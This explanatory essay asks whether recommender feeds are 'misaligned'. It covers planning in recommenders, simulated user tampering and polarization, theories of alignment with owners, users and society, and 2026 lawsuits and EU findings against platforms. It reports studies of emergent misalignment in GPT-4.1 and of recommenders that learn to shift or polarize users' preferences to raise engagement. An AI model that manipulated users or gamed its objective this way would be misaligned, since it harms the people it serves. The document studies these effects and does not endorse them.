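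These experiments used fixed answers, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers it produces itself. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written. When they repeated the exact training instruction in the test, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. They also cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's own reinforcement learning. That makes it less likely that the effect occurs only when a model copies fixed answers.

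### How much of the setup to blame

The formula −log P(y | x) is the same whether a model is trained on Spanish answers, cheating programs or odd tastes in music, so it can't explain why some results are good and others bad. The answers alone can't explain it either, because training on the same cheating programs made one model cheat and helped another write correct code, depending on a sentence of instructions.

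A reward can still literally be to blame for a particular result. If developers keep the model, the data and the instructions the same, change only the reward and get better behavior, the old reward was at fault in that setup. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is a claim of this kind, though its published account doesn't include the comparison that would prove it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how the same reward would work with another model or other instructions.

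It is easier to defend calling a whole training setup misaligned, because the setup includes everything that shapes the model. But the verdict still depends on which situations people test. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code presented as teaching examples seemed harmless when the model was tested with ordinary questions, but a teacher who mentioned her class to the model might have concluded otherwise.

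## Whether a recommender contains an agent after all

The two-post ranker is easy to call agentless because it only multiplies, adds and sorts. Some recommenders do more, and people disagree about how much more. Shah wrote that recommender systems don't act deliberately or plan in unfamiliar situations. Ivan Vendrov replied in the comments under his and Nixon's essay that he thought this was their real disagreement. He wrote that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning were a small but growing share of the total and could certainly carry out "complex novel sequences of actions" toward an objective. He added that they kept meeting new situations because the world kept changing.

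Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. In most cases Shah knew of, it seemed better to think of such systems as repeating what had worked well in the past. He thought the only exceptions might be the largest uses of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. Another commenter argued that social media companies have an obvious incentive to spend billions on systems that keep people on their platforms. Shah replied that this was a reason to consider the hypothesis, but not to conclude that it was likely a real concern.

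It is hard to tell from a recommender's behavior alone whether it contains an agent. A chess player who has memorized a winning line makes the same moves as one who works it out, until the opponent does something unexpected. Knowing how engineers built the recommender helps answer the question.

### Predicting the next click

Suppose the user is about to see two posts in a row, and the feed has a third candidate for the first slot, Post C, which is a rant by people from a rival town. She will probably scroll past it, but it will leave her angrier and more likely to comment on the next post.

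| First post | Its score | Score of the next post | Total, with the next post counted at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

A ranker that predicts the next click uses only the first column of scores, so it shows A. It represents the user's past actions and the chances of her possible responses to each post. Its horizon is one post, and it cannot account for how C would change her mood.

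X's ranker works like this even though its predictive model is adapted from Grok-1, a large language model. Using a chatbot's architecture therefore doesn't make a ranker plan. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that Grok's role in ordering the feed remains unclear, so the system in use may differ from this description.

### Training on what happens later

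Engineers can also train a recommender on everything that follows a recommendation. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, did this with a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. Each track earns a reward r, which is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user hears. The recommender's objective is the total for a listening session, with each later reward counting for less:

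R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ = 0.9

The training method, REINFORCE, goes through recorded sessions. If π(a | x) is the probability of recommending track a to a user with history x, each recorded choice changes the model's internal numbers in proportion to

R · ∇ log π(a | x)

where R is the return from that point on and ∇ gives the direction that makes the choice more likely. The method also reweights the sessions, because an older recommender chose the tracks in them.

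With the three posts, this kind of training would come to favor C if the records contained enough sessions that began with C. The finished model takes in a history and gives C a high probability because C preceded good sessions in the past. It needn't contain a prediction that C makes people angry. Although the training objective covers the whole session, the model makes one choice at a time without working out what will follow. This is close to what Shah described, although such a model can also apply what it has learned to histories it has never seen.

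YouTube has tested a REINFORCE recommender on its users. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one version raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed. The experiments the survey lists compare ways of collecting and reweighting old data, so they don't show that the gain came from optimizing over a longer horizon.

### Simulating the user before choosing

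Matveev and colleagues then added a step that does look like planning. They trained a second model to predict how a user will respond to a track. Before recommending a track, their software simulates several possible continuations of the session, each up to eight tracks long. In each simulation, the recommender picks a track, the second model predicts the user's response, the recommender picks another track based on that response, and so on. The software then recommends only the first track of the continuation with the highest total predicted reward.

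Choosing among the three posts, such a system could pick C even if no recorded session had begun with it. It would only need to predict that C makes this user more likely to comment and that the next post would then get more comments.

Simulating more continuations raised the predicted return for every model tested. One model had learned only from tracks that people liked or heard to the end, without regard to the rest of the session. With simulation added, it did slightly better than the model trained on whole sessions. Knowing how a recommender was trained therefore isn't enough to tell whether it plans, because engineers can add planning afterward.

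This evidence has a serious weakness, which Matveev and colleagues acknowledge. The same model of the user chose and graded the continuations, so the higher scores don't show that real listeners would be more satisfied. They ran all their tests on recorded data and haven't reported a trial with users.

### Recommenders that write the next item

Many of the newest systems are generative recommenders, which work like language models. They give each item a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training. The model first learns to predict the items that users chose next. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, where it generates a set of candidates (16 in the paper's experiments) and earns a reward if one of them matches the recorded choice.

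Although this setup uses reinforcement learning, its horizon is only one item. If a user bought a stapler, the training penalizes recommending printer ink, even if she might equally well have bought that. Chen and colleagues found that this improves the top of the list but makes the rest worse. On a dataset of office products, the share of cases in which the right item was among the model's top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. A system trained this way learns to predict what people did next, so Vendrov can't infer from the words "reinforcement learning" alone that it carries out long sequences of actions toward a goal.

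Chen and colleagues list such systems at Taobao, JD and Pinterest, where the model passes a hundred or more candidates to a separate ranker. OneRec, built by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, can replace the whole chain. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps and could draw on a user's last 100,000 videos.

OneRec's first version produced a list of videos for a whole session. *OneRec* (2025) explains that the model learned from sessions that met certain standards, such as the user having watched at least five videos. Its output covers several steps, but a model can learn to imitate good sessions without comparing what would follow from different lists.

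Later versions generate 512 candidates, and a reward model can select among them. Chen and colleagues report that showing users OneRec's own top choices raised time in the app by 0.01% over the old system, while selecting with the reward model raised it by 0.54%. Most of the gain came from a step that scores candidates and picks the best, which resembles the two-post ranker. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec's training brings it into agreement with this reward model but doesn't optimize long-term reward. They add that OneRec-Think, a version with language-model reasoning, mostly uses that reasoning to predict the next interaction.

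At Yandex Music, one generative model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two stages of ranking, and active users rose by 1.41%. According to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), the model learned to rank entirely from the scores of a larger "teacher" ranker. Any foresight in its ranking probably comes from the teacher.

### Simulated users whose tastes can change

A recommender can score well by finding posts that suit the user, or by changing the user so that the available posts appeal more. Three groups of researchers have used simulated users to test when the second happens.

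*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preference as a direction, measured in degrees. All users start near 130°. They become more predictable near 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who move there. The paper compares a recommender trained only on the next response, one trained on long-run engagement, and one trained with a penalty for pulling users away from their starting preferences or from the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

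They then scored the items that users chose by three standards:

| Recommender | User's current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender looks best when judged by users' current preferences and worst when judged by their earlier ones. It moved nearly all users' preferences to the same region. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, though less strongly, so influence on users doesn't by itself prove that a system is optimizing for the long run.

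Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-run training would lead to manipulation, and they say not all real settings will be like this. Their rule for how preferences change comes from economic theory, and they can't guarantee that real users follow it. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender that made 30 recommendations of political articles to a user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan and so more likely to click on articles from their own side.

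The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user's type. It then showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing articles. Each of these initially earned about 0.3 fewer expected clicks, because her chance of clicking was 10% instead of 40%. For the second half, it showed her mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, articles that suited them.

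A recommender trained with Q-learning can give up clicks now to get more later, which looks very much like a plan, without imagining the user becoming angrier. Training builds up an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and the finished recommender picks the action with the highest estimate. A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, so the polarizing strategy had little advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing it anyway. However, they had written the polarizing effect into the simulation, and they say little can be learned from their results about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

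The published live tests don't fill this gap. YouTube reports viewing time and videos viewed, and Yandex reports active users. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) treats time in the app as its most important metric. A platform could raise any of these numbers by serving people's existing tastes better or by changing their tastes, and no one can tell which from the numbers alone.

### When the loop looks ahead and the model doesn't

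*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a short-sighted model can behave as if it were investing in the future. In the paper's simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 per round on average, and always defecting earns −0.5. Programs trained to count only the current round almost always defected, as intended.

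The next experiment added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Now the programs often cooperated, especially when there were many of them. The outer loop copied programs that happened to cooperate because they did better over time, though no program had started counting future rewards.

This happened even when the loop replaced programs after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the loop compares scores. Behavior that looks farsighted may therefore come from this correlation, without anything in the system planning ahead.

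They also simulated a toy news site. Showing people an article raised their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender only had to predict clicks. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed faster. The loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. As in the other studies, the researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation.

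The agent in a feed could be the deployed model, the process that keeps retraining and replacing it, or the company. Vendrov and Nixon had the process in mind when they counted thousands of engineers as part of the optimization. Engineers who test two versions of a feed and keep the one with more engagement are doing by hand roughly what Krueger's outer loop does automatically. In a one-day test, neither version gains much from changing its users, but in a six-month test where each version keeps the same users, a version can win by making its users easier to engage.

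The engineers are agents, and they could decide to make users angrier. But they could also pick the version with the best metrics without knowing why it scores better. The process would then have selected for manipulation, even though neither the model nor any engineer aimed at it. Whether the company as a whole can have aims is a separate question.

### Telling pursuit from selection

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. Researchers can create such a world in a simulation but not on a real platform. Meeting the test also doesn't show that a recommender is trying to change users' preferences. A model without any such aim would meet it if training led the model to recommend certain content only because that content changes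 users' preferences.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that a learner can learn about, and one that it pursues. By "pursues" they mean only that the learner does what the incentive rewards, which is not enough to determine whether a recommender has a goal.

One way to find out is to change what leads to engagement after training. Suppose some users find rants like C funny, and their histories show that the rants calm them down. A recommender that repeats what worked before will keep showing them C until someone retrains it. One that predicts how C will affect each user and compares the results can drop C immediately. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their recommender on users it hadn't been trained on, and it used the same strategy. But those users differed only in their starting tastes and became polarized by the same rule, so a recommender that only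 repeats what worked before could have done the same.

Researchers can also change a recommender's predictions directly. In Matveev's system, they could change only the predicted later responses and see whether the recommendation changes. In a single large network, they would first have to find where it represents the user's later behavior, if it does so at all. If altering that representation doesn't change what the network recommends, the network isn't choosing posts for their later effects, even if those posts bring a lot of engagement.

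The two-post ranker would pass a limited version of this test, since changing the predicted chance of a comment can change the order. But it predicts only the user's response to a single post. Matveev's system is designed to choose tracks for their predicted effect on the rest of the session. That fits the loose definition of a goal from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. It doesn't clearly fit Ngo's stricter one, which requires learned goals, because engineers wrote the formula that rewards likes and listening. Even on the motivational view, someone who accepts the loose definition could call such a recommender literally misaligned with a listener who wanted to stop after two songs.

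## Misaligned with whom: users, owners or society

A recommender that plans eight songs ahead may keep a listener on the sofa when she meant to stop after two. If the company behind it wants long sessions, the recommender does what its owner wants, and it seems odd to call it misaligned. The listener's complaint seems to be with the company, just as children chased off a shared path by a neighbor's well-trained guard dog have a complaint against the dog's owner.

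Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed amplifies posts that clash with users' values. In an online discussion of the finding, someone who had called the feed misaligned in a headline then questioned that label, asking whether the feed was just aligned with its owner's motives, such as profit, as one would expect of a company's product.

The objection works against people who call a feed misaligned without saying with whom. It doesn't show that the feed is aligned with its users, because a feed can suit X but not them. It also depends on the feed suiting X. Epstein and colleagues compared posts with users' values, not with the company's interests, so their study doesn't show whether it does. Owners don't always get what they want from a feed, as Facebook found when its 2018 ranking score spread divisive posts.

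The person who had asked the question summed up another participant's reply as saying that the feed was misaligned with broad human values, but not unexpectedly. This summary separates whose interests the feed damages from whether anyone meant it to, two questions that the word "misaligned" tends to conflate.

### What a subscription proves

The Netflix engineer who couldn't see what "aligned" meant argued that if people pay for what they want, a company funded by subscriptions does best by giving it to them. On this view, such a company can be misaligned with people only if their spending doesn't match what they want.

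Another participant told the engineer that what people want in the moment isn't always what they would endorse on reflection, and that what they would endorse is harder to specify but can be studied. The engineer replied that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality TV. The engineer then asked: if Netflix followed what people say they want and more of them canceled, would that mean they had truly wanted not to subscribe?

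Subscriptions give a streaming company some reason to serve its customers well, since a customer who regrets every evening with the service can stop paying for it. But she pays one price for the whole catalog, so her payments may not show the company which ranker is better for her. Suppose the service costs $15 a month and is worth $18 to her when its ranker favors cliffhanger series, but $25 when it favors films she is glad to have seen. She sensibly pays in both cases. If the cliffhanger series are cheaper to license, the company earns more with the ranker that is worse for her. A rival with the better ranker could win her over, but only if it also had the shows she wants.

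The subscription sets a minimum that the service has to reach, but it has little bearing on what the service does above that minimum. It sets no minimum for people who don't subscribe. If a popular series ridicules a town, for example, residents who don't subscribe can't cancel in protest.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. They point out that Christiano's definition seems to be about direct alignment, since the operator may want something that does other people a great deal of harm.

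Direct alignment can fail at three points. The operator may misjudge what they want, the operator may fail to convey it to the system, or the system may have the right goal but take the wrong actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds software to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants to avoid bias. The software infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted is the operator and the software produces the bias he was trying to prevent.

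In two other examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. In the first, he carries on, which Korinek and Balwit call a failure of social alignment. In the second, he is dismayed, and they treat it as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The examples differ only in Mark's reaction. Society bears the cost in both, so the second is presumably a social failure as well.

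The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Suppose putting post A above post B benefits the company by 5 units, harms the user by 3, and harms the residents of the insulted town by either 1 or 4, depending on how vicious the insult is.

| | Company | User | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, mild insult | +5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
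| A first, vicious insult | +5 | −3 | −4 | −2 |

If the company wants only money, the ranker is directly aligned in both rows. Social alignment requires it to strike the balance that society would choose, even if some externalities remain. A society that added up gains and losses would keep A on top in the first row but move B to the top in the second. One that cared most about whoever was worst off might prefer B in both.

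People disagree about such rules. Economists have known since Kenneth Arrow's work in 1950 that no general method turns everyone's rankings into one complete and consistent ranking, short of letting a single person decide. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system violates social alignment only if its choices contradict what society generally agrees on. The vicious insult may well violate this standard, but there may be no answer for the mild one. Many complaints about feeds, such as that they promote bad-tempered but legal political arguments, are probably like the case of the mild insult.

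It is also unclear whether the user's loss of 3 is an externality, because she chose to open the app. Korinek and Balwit count it as an externality when a system manipulates consumers into buying things on false pretexts, so the answer depends on whether she knew what she was agreeing to.

Their definitions, which refer to a system's goals, can apply to the ranker because they count anything as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, including companies, governments and image classifiers. Someone who wants a stricter definition of an agent can still use the distinction by asking whose interests the ranker's effects serve.

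### Neither misuse, misalignment nor accident

People often sort AI disasters in a similar way, by whose wishes led to them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad result. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers didn't. In an accident, nobody in charge wanted it, and it happened through error. Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that these categories don't help much with realistic cases.

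Grace gives the example of Bob, who can buy an AI system for planning business strategy that will determine whether his company thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as companies use gasoline vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on making twenty-first-century businesses succeed. This looks like misalignment because the strange values being satisfied are the AI's, but it also looks like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly. It could also be an accident, since the lawmakers who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace thinks this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy, because the AI offers people something they want at the expense of things they don't own or care about.

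Bob's case fits all three categories, but Mark's fits none of them if he carries on. He wants engagement, not polarization. His software, if it is like the two-post ranker, doesn't want anything. The polarization isn't an accident either, because he knows about it. He accepts it as a side effect, which is probably what companies that run feeds are most often accused of doing.

### Scores for a shop and its customer

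Kierans and colleagues try to quantify who is misaligned with whom. They score a population separately for each "problem area", so that two parties can agree in one area and conflict in another. For each pair of agents, they multiply the probability c that the two agents' goals are incompatible by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are how much each agent cares about the area, from 0 to 1. The score is the average over all pairs.

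One paper gives the example of a store's recommender. When a customer orders groceries for pickup, the recommender saves her time by suggesting familiar items. Late at night, it leads the same customer to buy clearance holiday items she doesn't need. She feels guilty, and the store has to give refunds.

| | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
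| Conflict between customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conflict between retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Misalignment score | 0.09 | 0.42 |

For household goods, the customer's weight is 0.6 and the recommender's is 1, so that pair contributes 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70. The other two pairs contribute 0.32 and 0.25, and the average of the three is 0.42. The score over both areas is 0.26. The example also quantifies the conflict between the recommender, which maximizes the value of each checkout, and its owner, which wants to move stock.

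The scores are no more reliable than the conflict values, which Kierans and colleagues chose for illustration. They also depend heavily on who is in the population. If the store has 98 customers like this one, most pairs are two customers with the same goal, so the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.02, although the recommender treats each customer as badly as before. Kierans and colleagues assume that every agent is equally likely to be picked, and advise keeping this assumption because they think it makes the model fairer. For a feed with one owner and millions of users, the conflict between a user and the feed is more informative than the population's score.

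The household score also depends on whether the recommender is treated as having a goal. If it stays in the population without one, it conflicts with nobody and the score drops to 0.11, even though the customer still ends up with the same pile of holiday decorations.

### Three places to look for the fault

A more recent account doesn't need the software to want anything. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the economists' principal who delegates a task. An AI system has no values of its own to bring to the task, but misalignment can still arise along three axes:

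- **Objectives:** the system's formal objective leaves out or distorts what the principal really wants.
- **Information:** the principal can't observe, understand or check what the system does.
- **Principals:** several people have a stake in the system, and they want different things.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts crime so that police can prevent it. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which reflect where police have patrolled. It sends more police to the same neighborhoods, where they make more arrests, and those arrests seem to confirm its predictions. The residents have the least power to correct its predictions.

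An improvement on one axis may not help on the others. Suppose the company behind the two-post ranker publishes its weights, as X has done. The user can then see why post A came first, but the ranking doesn't change. If the company then adds her predicted rating to the formula, the objective gets better for her but may get worse for advertisers.

LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned or misaligned only relative to some principal, and that complete alignment with everyone is incoherent for complex systems. On this view, people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and they need institutions to settle the answer. This fits feeds well, except for how it classifies users. LaCroix divides principals into "shareholders", who create, run, profit from or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects, and expects the worst conflicts between the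 two groups. The categories can overlap, but end users count as shareholders, so a user who complains about a company's feed is grouped with that company.

LaCroix also doubts that anyone can measure misalignment when the aims are complex, since people with a reliable measure of the gap could use it to build a better objective. This seems too strong, because a survey can reveal a gap without closing it. A company can ask a thousand users to rate what they saw last week and learn that its feed does badly. But it can't ask them about every post in advance, and if it trains software to predict their ratings, the predictions are a new proxy with errors of their own.

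### One feed in six cells

These distinctions let us say more exactly what might be wrong with the two-post ranker. In the table, a divergence is intended if someone who can change the formula knows about the divergence but keeps the formula, even if they would rather it had no such effect.

| Judged against | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | A team keeps the weight for comments at 5 to reach its quarterly goal, knowing that this will cost the company advertisers | The company wants loyal users and doesn't realize that posts like A drive them away |
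| The user | The company knows that she will regret reading A, but her comments bring in money | The company thinks her comments mean that she liked A |
| Third parties | The company knows that posts like A bring the town's residents abuse, and keeps promoting them | Nobody at the company has thought about the residents |

On the agent reading, the ranker is not misaligned in any of the cells, because it has no goals. In the left-hand column, the team is misaligned with its employer, and the managers who keep the formula are misaligned with the user and the residents. In the right-hand column, the staff are mistaken or thoughtless, which is different from having goals that conflict with someone else's.

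The stricter version of the process reading makes the ranker misaligned in all six cells, regardless of what anyone knew, as long as better predictions would do at least as much damage. But some people who hold this reading add that the process must be supposed to serve the target, to avoid calling a tree misaligned with a vegetable garden. With that condition, the ranker is no longer misaligned with the residents, because nobody built the feed for them, and whether it is misaligned with the user depends on what the company promised her. The owner's cells don't change, so the feed would be most clearly misaligned with its owner, which is not really what its critics mean.

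People who hold the mismatch reading would call every case an objective mismatch and reserve "misaligned" for bad goals. They could add that the company's proxy has failed only when the company's own aim suffers.

On the metaphor reading, the ranker isn't literally misaligned in any cell. It is easiest to say literally that the company betrayed the user when the company knows she will regret reading A. The metaphor is also most tempting in that case, because she feels that something has betrayed her.

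### Whether the word excuses the company

Some people worry that calling an algorithm misaligned excuses the company. The word can make the software sound responsible. It can also make a business decision sound like a technical fault, which moves the case from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. "Our feed was misaligned with our users" sounds like a problem engineers had just discovered, even if managers had known about it for years.

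Legal cases from 2026 offer some evidence on whether talking about what an algorithm does to people makes it harder to blame its owner. In March, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

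Kaley's lawyers focused on design because Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects companies from responsibility for what other people post. They argued that features like autoplay kept people on the platforms longer and less intentionally. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the companies as liable for harming Kaley's health "by designing their services to be addictive." The jury could reach this verdict without deciding whether any algorithm had goals.

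Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about harm it never wanted. On the agent reading, nobody in the right-hand column is misaligned, but a court may still make the company pay for the harm.

Other plaintiffs have tried to prove that social media companies cause harm deliberately, and ABC News reports thousands of similar lawsuits. A trial in Oakland, California, concerned claims that Meta had hidden the harms of social media to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It ended in August when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal settled the claims of 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Because the case was settled, no jury decided what Meta knew.

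A critic of such verdicts can still blame the company. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns readers about what they are applauding, but it begins by accusing Meta of "prioritizing growth metrics over user safety." That wording separates the metrics from users' interests without excusing the company that chose between them.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought the endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the law "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users." TikTok called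 the findings categorically false and promised to challenge them. It could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

A finding against infinite scroll or autoplay doesn't cover the recommender, because those features are separate from ranking. In July, however, the European Commission's findings against Instagram and Facebook included personalized recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). In November, the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission describes a process that can harm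 some users without attributing a motive to it, and holds TikTok responsible.

These cases show that people can say what an algorithm does to its users and still hold its owner to account, but they don't test the word "misaligned" itself. A jury that heard a witness call the feed misaligned might blame the company less. This is a reasonable worry because Petersen and Almor found that describing AI as an agent influences how people divide responsibility. Speakers can reduce the risk by saying whom the feed is misaligned with and who knew about it.

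The November findings concern how TikTok assessed and reduced the risks of its feed. When the law requires a company to look for such risks, the company can't defend itself by showing that nobody there had thought about them.

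## Whether optimizing engagement harms users and society

The Los Angeles jury decided that two platforms had harmed one young woman. Its verdict doesn't settle whether ranking posts by engagement is bad for users in general, or for people who never open the app. On the motivational view, the answer doesn't affect whether a feed is misaligned, because only the feed's aims count. On the other readings, a feed is misaligned with its users only if raising engagement damages or neglects what they want.

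To test whether ranking by engagement causes harm, some researchers compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Others keep the ranked feed but move certain posts up or down. Others pay people to leave a platform altogether, which tests ranking much less directly. People who leave Facebook also stop seeing their friends' photos and gain free time, so a change in their mood may have little to do with the order of the posts.

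### How longer visits can leave people worse off

A company that ranks by engagement usually assumes that people's behavior reveals what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host would be more likely to guess right if the guest had emptied a bowl of salad.

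Their model divides a user into two parts. One plans ahead, and its preferences count as what she really wants. The other is impulsive and simply reacts to the post in front of it. After each post, there is a probability q that the planning part still wants more. There is also a probability p that the post is so "moreish" that the impulsive part moves on to the next one before the planning part can object. The expected length of a visit, in posts, is

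T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of posts she wants, and the second is the number she sees after she would rather have stopped. If v is the average value of a post she wants and W is what she could get from spending the same time elsewhere, her expected utility is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten posts.

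| Feed | Posts she wants | Posts she sees after that | Length of visit, T | Utility, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting, q ≈ 0.93 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish, p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish, p ≈ 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish, p = 0.9 | She stays away | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

Her visit lengthens from 10 posts to 14 whether the posts become more interesting or more moreish, but her utility rises to 7 if they become more interesting and falls to 1 if they become more moreish. A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell which change caused the increase. If it keeps making the posts more moreish, her visits get longer until the app is worth nothing to her, and then she quits.

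Posts that are hard to put down aren't always bad for her, since they may also be good. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, her utility climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it misreads their behavior, so an objective mismatch can arise even when everyone involved means well. However, the model assumes that the planning part's preferences are those of the whole person. The Netflix engineer who noticed that people ask for documentaries and then watch reality TV might disagree with that assumption.

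*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, optimizing only for engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, however much weight the platform gives to the future. Recommending a more varied set of items gives users much more utility with little loss of engagement, even though the platform can't measure that utility.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society instead of a single user. Its members repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbors or cheat them, and they tend to copy neighbors who do well. A member who has a cheating neighbor can ask a recommender for a new one. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximize the number of these requests, as a stand-in for engagement, and others to maximize the number of members who end up cooperating.

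The engagement maximizers generally left few people cooperating. One reason is that only people with cheating neighbors ask for new neighbors, so recommending cheats leads to more requests. The exception was a society of 30 members, where the best engagement maximizer left about half cooperating. These results show only what could happen, because Carvalho built the link between discontent and engagement into the simulation, much as other researchers built changing tastes into theirs.

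Carvalho also let people switch recommenders. At first, 10% of the population used a recommender that suggested cooperators, and everyone else used one that suggested people at random, as a stand-in for an engagement maximizer. The recommender that suggested cooperators spread to more than half the population. But Carvalho's users kept their neighbors when they switched, whereas someone who leaves a real platform may lose touch with friends there.

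### The case against the early evidence

Models like these can't show that real feeds do harm, and for a long time there was little good evidence either way. Shah checked the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had cited for specific harms. Two led to news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third led to a paper about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and he saw no connection to the harm in question. The fourth was about phones reducing people's ability to think, and he asked why anyone should blame recommender systems for that rather than, for example, email.

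Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific problems was "quite weak and speculative". He said he had come around to this view over the previous year and should have made his uncertainty clearer. But he didn't think the case for working on recommenders depended on that evidence, because he expected some changes, such as ranking posts by users' considered judgments, to help even if feeds weren't causing any particular problem.

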